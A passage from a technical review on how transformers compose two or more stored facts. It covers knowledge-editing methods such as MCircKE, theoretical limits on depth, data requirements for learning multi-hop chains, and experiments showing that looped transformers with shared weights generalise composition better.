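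This is good evidence that these kinds of practice do little to make a new first fact usable, but not that practice is unnecessary in general. Models trained from scratch usually needed two-hop examples to learn to compose at all, and the training text of pretrained models may have contained the equivalent. LEGIBLE may succeed without two-hop questions only because pretraining has already taught the model the second hop.

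### Changing only the parts that the question uses

In *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) argue that it matters which weights an edit changes. Their method, MCircKE, compares the model's internal activity on a two-hop question with its activity on a matching question about someone else, such as Lionel Messi instead of the football coach Fernando Santos. It uses this comparison to estimate how much each connection between parts of the network contributes to the answer, and keeps the few thousand strongest. It then fine-tunes only the parts those connections join, using only the new fact.

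The table shows accuracy on MQuAKE questions with two to four hops.

| | GPT-2 Large | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple fine-tuning | 24% | 26% | 10% |
| CaKE | 35% | 41% | 56% |
| MCircKE | 50% | 49% | 59% |

The advantage over CaKE is large in the smallest model but only three percentage points in GPT-J. When Zhao and colleagues added CaKE's practice questions to MCircKE in GPT-2 Large, accuracy fell from 68% to 54% on two-hop questions but rose on four-hop questions.

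An experiment with 1,000 edits in GPT-2 Large tested whether it matters which weights are changed. MCircKE reached 68% on multi-hop questions, compared with 39% for changing the whole network and 15% for changing a random part of the same size. The random version is a poor control because it recalled only 26% of the new facts themselves. Changing only the feedforward layers is a more informative comparison because that version recalled 59% of the new facts, almost as many as changing the whole network (61%). It answered only 26% of the multi-hop questions, so attention weights seem to matter for using a new fact, even though the feedforward layers can store it.

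These results don't settle whether MCircKE makes the new fact usable as a first hop, because Zhao and colleagues don't report separate scores for questions that end in the newly learned object. They found that editing moves the new bridge entity from a median rank of 1,072 to 34 in the logit lens at the last layer. But this rank measures how close the model is to outputting the entity's name, and Shi found that training a model to output the name at the bridge barely helps the second hop. Measuring the distance to the entity's own hidden state in the middle layers would be a better test.

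## Depth limits and networks that reuse their layers

A forward pass goes through a fixed number of layers, which must limit how many relations a network can apply one after another. Theorists have proved several such limits, but none rules out two hops in a network with dozens of layers. Experiments on small networks are more informative, especially those where the network runs the same layers more than once.

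### What one attention layer can't do

The best-known limit comes from *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024). For the *Ulysses* example, the paper's prompt would list who wrote each of n novels and the birth cities of n authors, then ask where the author of *Ulysses* was born. A single attention layer has to produce the answer at the position of the novel's title in the question.

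The proof treats the layer as a conversation among three people. Xavier knows which novel the question is about, Grace knows who wrote each novel, and Faye knows where each author was born. Grace and Faye can send messages to Xavier but can't talk to each other. Grace can just send the author's name, "Joyce". Faye doesn't know which author it is, so her message has to cover every author Xavier might need. There are nⁿ ways to assign n cities to n authors, so a complete list takes n log₂ n bits. If her message is shorter, at least two lists produce the same message, and Xavier can't tell which one is right.

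An attention head computes a weighted average over the tokens it reads. Faye's tokens contribute d numbers for the weighted sum and one for the total weight. With H heads and p bits per number, her message has H(d + 1)p bits, so the layer must sometimes fail if

H(d + 1)p < n log₂ n.

For example, a layer with 32 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number can carry about 66,000 bits, enough for roughly 5,300 authors. With 10,000 authors and randomly assigned facts, the theorem implies that the layer gets at least 17% of questions wrong.

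The argument no longer holds with a second layer, as Peng and colleagues acknowledge. After the first layer, the vector at *Ulysses* can encode Joyce, and attention in the second layer can use that vector to find the sentence about his birthplace. This amounts to letting Xavier ask Faye a question after hearing from Grace. The theorem also covers only facts in the prompt. If a fact is in the weights, a feedforward layer can supply it at the position where it is used, so no other token has to send it.

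Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved a limit for networks with several layers. In their task, the network applies L functions in sequence, and most of them also need a second input from the end of the prompt. A small network with L + 1 layers can do this, but a network with L layers has to grow with the length of the prompt. For a prompt of n tokens, their theorem rules out networks in which

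Hdp ≤ n^(1/2^(4L)).

This bound places almost no constraint on real networks. With two layers the exponent is 1/256, so for a prompt of a million tokens the right-hand side is about 1.06, far below the value of Hdp in any real network. The theorem shows that one more layer can make a large difference in principle, but not how many layers a real model needs to combine two facts.

### Learning two, three and four hops

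In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao and colleagues measured what multi-hop reasoning requires by training 12-layer GPT-2-style models from scratch on invented people linked by relations such as "instructor" and "advisor". The training text contained every individual fact and a sample of multi-hop questions, such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?". The test used other questions about the same people.

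The table gives the smallest number of training questions, among the amounts tested, with which a model answered more than 80% of new questions correctly. The percentages in the table are shares of all possible questions of that length.

| Hops | 250 people, 10 relations | 500 people, 20 relations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,000 (80%) | 20,000 (50%) |
| 3 | 20,000 (40%) | 200,000 (25%) |
| 4 | 80,000 (16%) | 2,000,000 (12.5%) |

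Each extra hop multiplied the data requirement by four to ten. Larger models, with up to 770 million parameters, showed the same growth. But the required share of possible questions fell, because each extra hop multiplies the number of possible questions by the number of relations, which is a larger factor.

The amount of training data a model needs seems to depend more on the variety of combinations than on the length of the chain. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation in each of the first two hops, a model learned four-hop questions from 20,000 examples instead of 2 million.

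A curriculum that started with two-hop questions, then added three-hop and finally four-hop ones, also helped. It reduced the number of four-hop questions needed from 2 million to 100,000, though the model also saw 132,000 shorter questions. Mixing the same questions from the start helped much less. Patching at different stages of training suggests that the order matters because the model first learned the early lookups and then built the later ones on top of them. Even with the curriculum, three hops needed twice the base amount of data and four hops needed five times the base amount.

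Yao and colleagues also varied the number of layers, using the smaller set of people and the amounts of data in the table.

| Layers | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 13% | 25% |
| 3 | 96% | 55% | 38% |
| 4 | 97% | 100% | 83% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 95% |

The models needed three layers to exceed 90% on two-hop questions, four on three-hop questions and five on four-hop questions, because each lookup depends on the result of the previous one. In a 12-layer model trained on four-hop questions, all the lookups happened at the last token. Changing the first bridge entity had the most effect in layer 1, and changing the second mattered mainly in layers 2 and 3. These questions name the relations before the person, as ordinary English does, so sequential composition doesn't depend on the entity-first order of most artificial datasets.

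Yao and colleagues support the link between hops and layers with a theorem. For k hops and some worst-case set of relations, a network needs at least

L ≥ k / (8pdH)

layers, where d is now the width of the whole network. The proof assumes that the name of the starting person doesn't affect where attention looks. The tokens before the name can then pass on only a limited summary of the relations, and that summary has to distinguish all the different functions that k relations can produce. The number of such functions can grow exponentially with k, so the summary has to get longer, which requires more layers or larger ones.

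However, this theorem can't explain the table, because the theorem requires only one layer for every 1.2 million hops in a network as wide as the smallest GPT-2, with 16 bits per number. The table's pattern of about one extra layer per hop is an experimental result about how these models learn to do the task.

By that measure, a model with 32 or 80 layers has far more depth than it needs for two hops. If such a model still fails, the second fact may not be stored in the layers above the first lookup.

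### One question in two loops

A looped transformer tests this explanation, since running the lower layers again should supply the missing fact. Back-patching attempts this in a finished model, whereas a looped network trains with the repetition built in. If f is the block of layers and h(t) the hidden states after t loops, then

h(t + 1) = f(h(t)).

Take a block of four layers that runs twice on the three tokens "*Ulysses*, author, city of birth":

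1. In the first loop, the position of "author" reads *Ulysses*, and the block looks up Joyce. The position of "city of birth" can't yet look up a birthplace, because no vector it can read represents Joyce early enough.
2. The hidden states at all three positions go back into the first layer. The vector at "author" now represents Joyce.
3. In the second loop, the position of "city of birth" reads that vector. The block can now use the same stored fact that it uses to answer "Joyce, city of birth", and it produces Dublin.

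The network therefore needs to store Joyce's birthplace only once. But the vector for Joyce must also be in a form the first layer can use, and that layer normally receives "Joyce" as an input token.

### Facts never used in a second hop

Ordinary networks trained from scratch couldn't use a fact in the second hop if it had never appeared there in training. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* tested looping as a remedy, using an eight-layer network whose top four layers shared their weights with the bottom four. The looped network had the same training data as the ordinary one.

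| First fact | Second fact | Ordinary | Looped |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | In-distribution | 100% | 100% |
| Out-of-distribution | In-distribution | Over 80% | 97% |
| In-distribution | Out-of-distribution | Near 0% | 97% |
| Out-of-distribution | Out-of-distribution | Near 0% | 84% |

An appendix gives lower scores for the looped network, about 80% when only the first fact is out-of-distribution and 60% when both are. The higher scores may come from a deeper network, since adding layers improved the results. Even 60% is a large improvement from near zero.

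Sharing weights also changed how the network represents the bridge entity. The researchers compared the vector for the bridge entity at layer 5, where the second run begins, with the vector at layer 1 when the same entity is an input token. The cosine similarity between the two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if their directions are unrelated, was 0.81 in the looped network and almost exactly 0 in the ordinary one.

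The remedy also worked on real facts, though still in models trained from scratch. In an experiment with about 16,000 Wikidata facts written in natural language, a looped GPT-style network answered 79% of questions correctly when only the second fact was out-of-distribution, and 66% when both were. The researchers limited how often any one answer could appear for a given pair of relations, so guessing the most common answer would score at most about 20%.

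Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, found similar results in an artificial world of the same size. They trained a four-layer block that ran one, two, four or eight times, and tested it on questions in which both facts were out-of-distribution. With one run, it never learned to answer them. With two, it needed about 7,000 passes through the training data to reach its final accuracy, and with four, about 2,000. An ordinary eight-layer network, which is as deep as the block run twice, stayed at zero accuracy.

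The looped networks, like ordinary ones, first memorised the training questions and only much later answered new in-distribution questions, once the bridge entity had become readable. Unlike ordinary networks, they then had a further stage. After they could answer almost all of the in-distribution questions, they learned to combine out-of-distribution facts.

Patching showed a further problem in the ordinary eight-layer network. With in-distribution facts, the bridge entity was readable by about layer 5 and affected the answer. With out-of-distribution facts, it became readable only from layer 7, leaving almost no layers for the second hop. So the upper layers lack the fact needed for the second hop, and the bridge entity may also reach them too late. Lateness was probably less of a problem in the ordinary network from *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, because that network answered over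 80% of questions where only the first fact was out-of-distribution.

### When looping isn't enough

Looping doesn't always produce composition. In *DiscoLoop*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a network with two loops on two separate worlds of 5,000 facts each. The training data included every fact from both worlds, but two-hop questions only from the first. The network then correctly answered 71% of new two-hop questions about the first world and only 8% of those about the second.

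One loop was enough to recall every single fact in both worlds, so a missing fact wasn't the problem. The first hop had also succeeded, since after the first loop the logit lens gave the correct bridge entity a probability of almost 1 in both worlds. But the hidden state's cosine similarity to that entity's input vector was only about 0.3.

Between the two loops, Fu and colleagues therefore took the entity that the network ranked highest at the first relation and mixed its input vector into the hidden state there. When the vector and the hidden state had about equal weight, accuracy rose to nearly 100% in both worlds, with no further training. Their DiscoLoop architecture does something similar automatically at every position.

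This is good evidence that a late bridge entity can also be in the wrong form. The repair resembles a one-word chain of thought because it turns the first result back into a standard input, but the network never writes the word.

It's less clear why this network did so much worse than the other looped ones. Fu and colleagues gave it two-hop examples at a rate of two per fact in the first world, compared with 7.2 per in-distribution fact in the other studies. The second world also had no links to the first, so none of the second world's entities served as a bridge in training. Either difference could have made training less likely to produce consistent representations of entities.

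### Longer chains with more loops

If a loop repeats a lookup, more loops should allow longer chains. Kohli and colleagues tested this with 200 entities and 10 relations. Training moved on to the next chain length whenever the network reached 95% accuracy on the current one. A four-layer block learned chains of up to 13 hops with six loops and 16 hops with eight. When the number of loops varied randomly during training, with a maximum of eight, it learned chains of up to 22 hops.

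Some trained networks could handle more hops when given extra loops at test time. The network trained with six loops reached 17 hops, and the one trained with eight reached 24. Networks trained with four loops or fewer did not benefit, and the others became less accurate with too many extra loops, which Kohli and colleagues call overthinking. The results also depended on how they initialized the weights. With the usual random initialization, five runs of the same network behaved very differently.

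In an earlier version of the experiment, networks answered 80-hop questions, but patching showed that they mostly used the last few relations and ignored the rest. In that dataset, several entities could share the same object, as several people can have the same teacher. Chains from different starting points therefore tended to merge, and after enough hops the last few relations almost determined the answer. Kohli and colleagues fixed this by making every relation map different subjects to different objects.

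These networks trained on only 15,000 questions for each chain length, even though the number of possible questions rises tenfold with every hop. They seem to avoid the exponential growth in training data that Yao and colleagues found, perhaps because a looped network can reuse one lookup at every step. But the two studies also used different curricula and facts, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of looping.

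Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Stored Facts Become Available in Looped Transformers?*, examined where the intermediate entities appear in these networks. Simple classifiers could read the bridge entities from the hidden states, and entities later in the chain appeared after more loops. To test whether the network used these entities, the researchers took ten-hop questions and replaced only the part of a hidden state that their classifier associated with the current entity. The replacement came from a question with a different start but the same remaining relations.

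Replacing the representation of an entity in one of the first five of six loops changed the answer to the one implied by the new entity in 79% to 99% of cases. From the second loop on, random changes of the same size produced that answer far less often. When the replacement represented the same entity reached through different relations, the answer stayed the same in more than 99.5% of cases. These results are among the clearest evidence of sequential composition in any trained network, because they show that the next steps depend on the entity and not on how the network reached it.

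One loop doesn't correspond to exactly one hop. After a change, the next two entities in the chain usually followed within a single further loop, and sometimes the third did too. A single fact can also take more than one loop to recall. In another experiment, Massoli and colleagues trained networks with an 11-layer block on invented biographies of 20,000 to 100,000 people. When the networks ran eight loops, the facts became almost fully readable after about half of the loops for the smallest set and after 84% of the loops for the largest.

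That delay came partly from the training method. When the researchers trained the network to give the right answer after every loop, almost all the information was readable after the first loop. A looped language model that recalls its first fact slowly could run out of loops before it finishes the second hop, but applying the training signal at earlier loops might prevent this.

### More depth or shared weights

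Looping a block of layers gives a network more layers to run in sequence and makes those layers share weights. Comparing one run of the block with several can't separate the effects of these two changes, but comparing the looped network with an ordinary one of equal depth controls for depth.

| Comparison at equal depth | Where the facts are | Looped | Separate layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, two out-of-distribution facts | Weights | 60% to 84% | Near 0% |
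| Kohli and colleagues, two out-of-distribution facts | Weights | Succeeds after long training | 0% |
| Sesodia and colleagues, learning rate 0.001 | Prompt | 5 of 5 runs succeed | 0 of 5 |
| Sesodia and colleagues, learning rate 0.0003 | Prompt | 5 of 5 runs succeed | 4 of 5 |

The last two rows come from *Inside the Loop* (Sesodia, Sock and colleagues, 2026), which compares a four-layer block run eight times with an ordinary 32-layer network that has eight times as many weights. Each prompt lists the links of a ring of 16 points in random order, and the network must name the point a given number of links from the start. The ordinary network never learned the task at the first learning rate, which sets how much the weights change at each training step, but it nearly always did at a lower one.

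Depth mattered too, since no network with a total depth of eight layers or less solved the task at the higher learning rate. But separate layers can follow the chain when the facts are in the prompt, and sharing weights mainly makes this easier to learn. The two kinds of network also solved the task differently. In the looped network, the intermediate points became readable a few layers apart. In the ordinary one, only the starting point was readable in the first 25 layers, and the remaining points of a four-link chain all became readable between layers 26 and 30.

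Facts stored in the weights are different, because an ordinary network needs a second copy of a fact in its upper layers to use it in the second hop. Adding more layers of the same kind wouldn't obviously produce that copy. Sharing weights between layers makes the copy unnecessary, which best explains the results in the first two rows of the table.

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* tested whether a second copy of the facts is enough without shared layers by training the lower and upper halves of an ordinary network separately on every individual fact. Accuracy was high when only the second fact was out-of-distribution, but fell to 15% when both were, compared with about 60% for the looped network in the same appendix. So the second copy accounts for part of the looped network's benefit, and the rest probably comes from both halves representing each entity the same way.

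None of these comparisons fully isolates the effect of sharing weights, because a looped network also has fewer weights than an ordinary network of the same depth. It therefore has less room to memorise combined answers, which could itself make it more likely to compose relations. A narrower ordinary network with the same depth and number of weights as the looped one would be a useful control.

Sharing weights doesn't force a network to repeat the same step. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) trained a two-layer block, run six or eight times, to follow eight links, and found that the block could reach the same answer through different sequences of intermediate outputs. Sharing weights does seem to favour working in order, however. In *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* (2026), Zhang, Hu and colleagues studied tasks that involve combining a long sequence of operations.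 Ordinary networks learned to combine separate parts in parallel, while looped ones learned to work through the sequence from one end.

### What carries over to ordinary networks

Looping can make a stored fact available for a second hop, but ordinary networks can also compose relations without it. The 12-layer models of Yao and colleagues composed up to four relations after enough training. When large pretrained models fail on facts that they have had less training in combining, the cause could still be that a stored fact is unavailable for the second hop, which looping would fix. The experiments here make this explanation plausible but don't test it, because all the networks were small and nearly all the facts were artificial.

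Results from larger looped models trained on ordinary text are mixed. *Tying the Loop* (2026) reports that in experiments with the looped model Ouro, looping didn't let the network store more facts per weight, but it preserved or improved the use of those facts in multi-hop questions. Kohli and colleagues describe a study of Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters, in which the logit lens revealed little evidence of step-by-step reasoning across loops. Good scores from a looped model, which GPT-6 Astra reportedly is, therefore don't establish that the model runs one lookup after another.

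If looping helps by making a second copy of each fact unnecessary, a large looped model should have its greatest advantage over an ordinary one of equal depth on facts that the training text rarely uses as a second hop, such as who won a prize in a particular person's birth year. The advantage should be much smaller on questions that go through a country. If the benefit came only from extra depth, there would be no reason to expect this difference between questions with the same number of hops.
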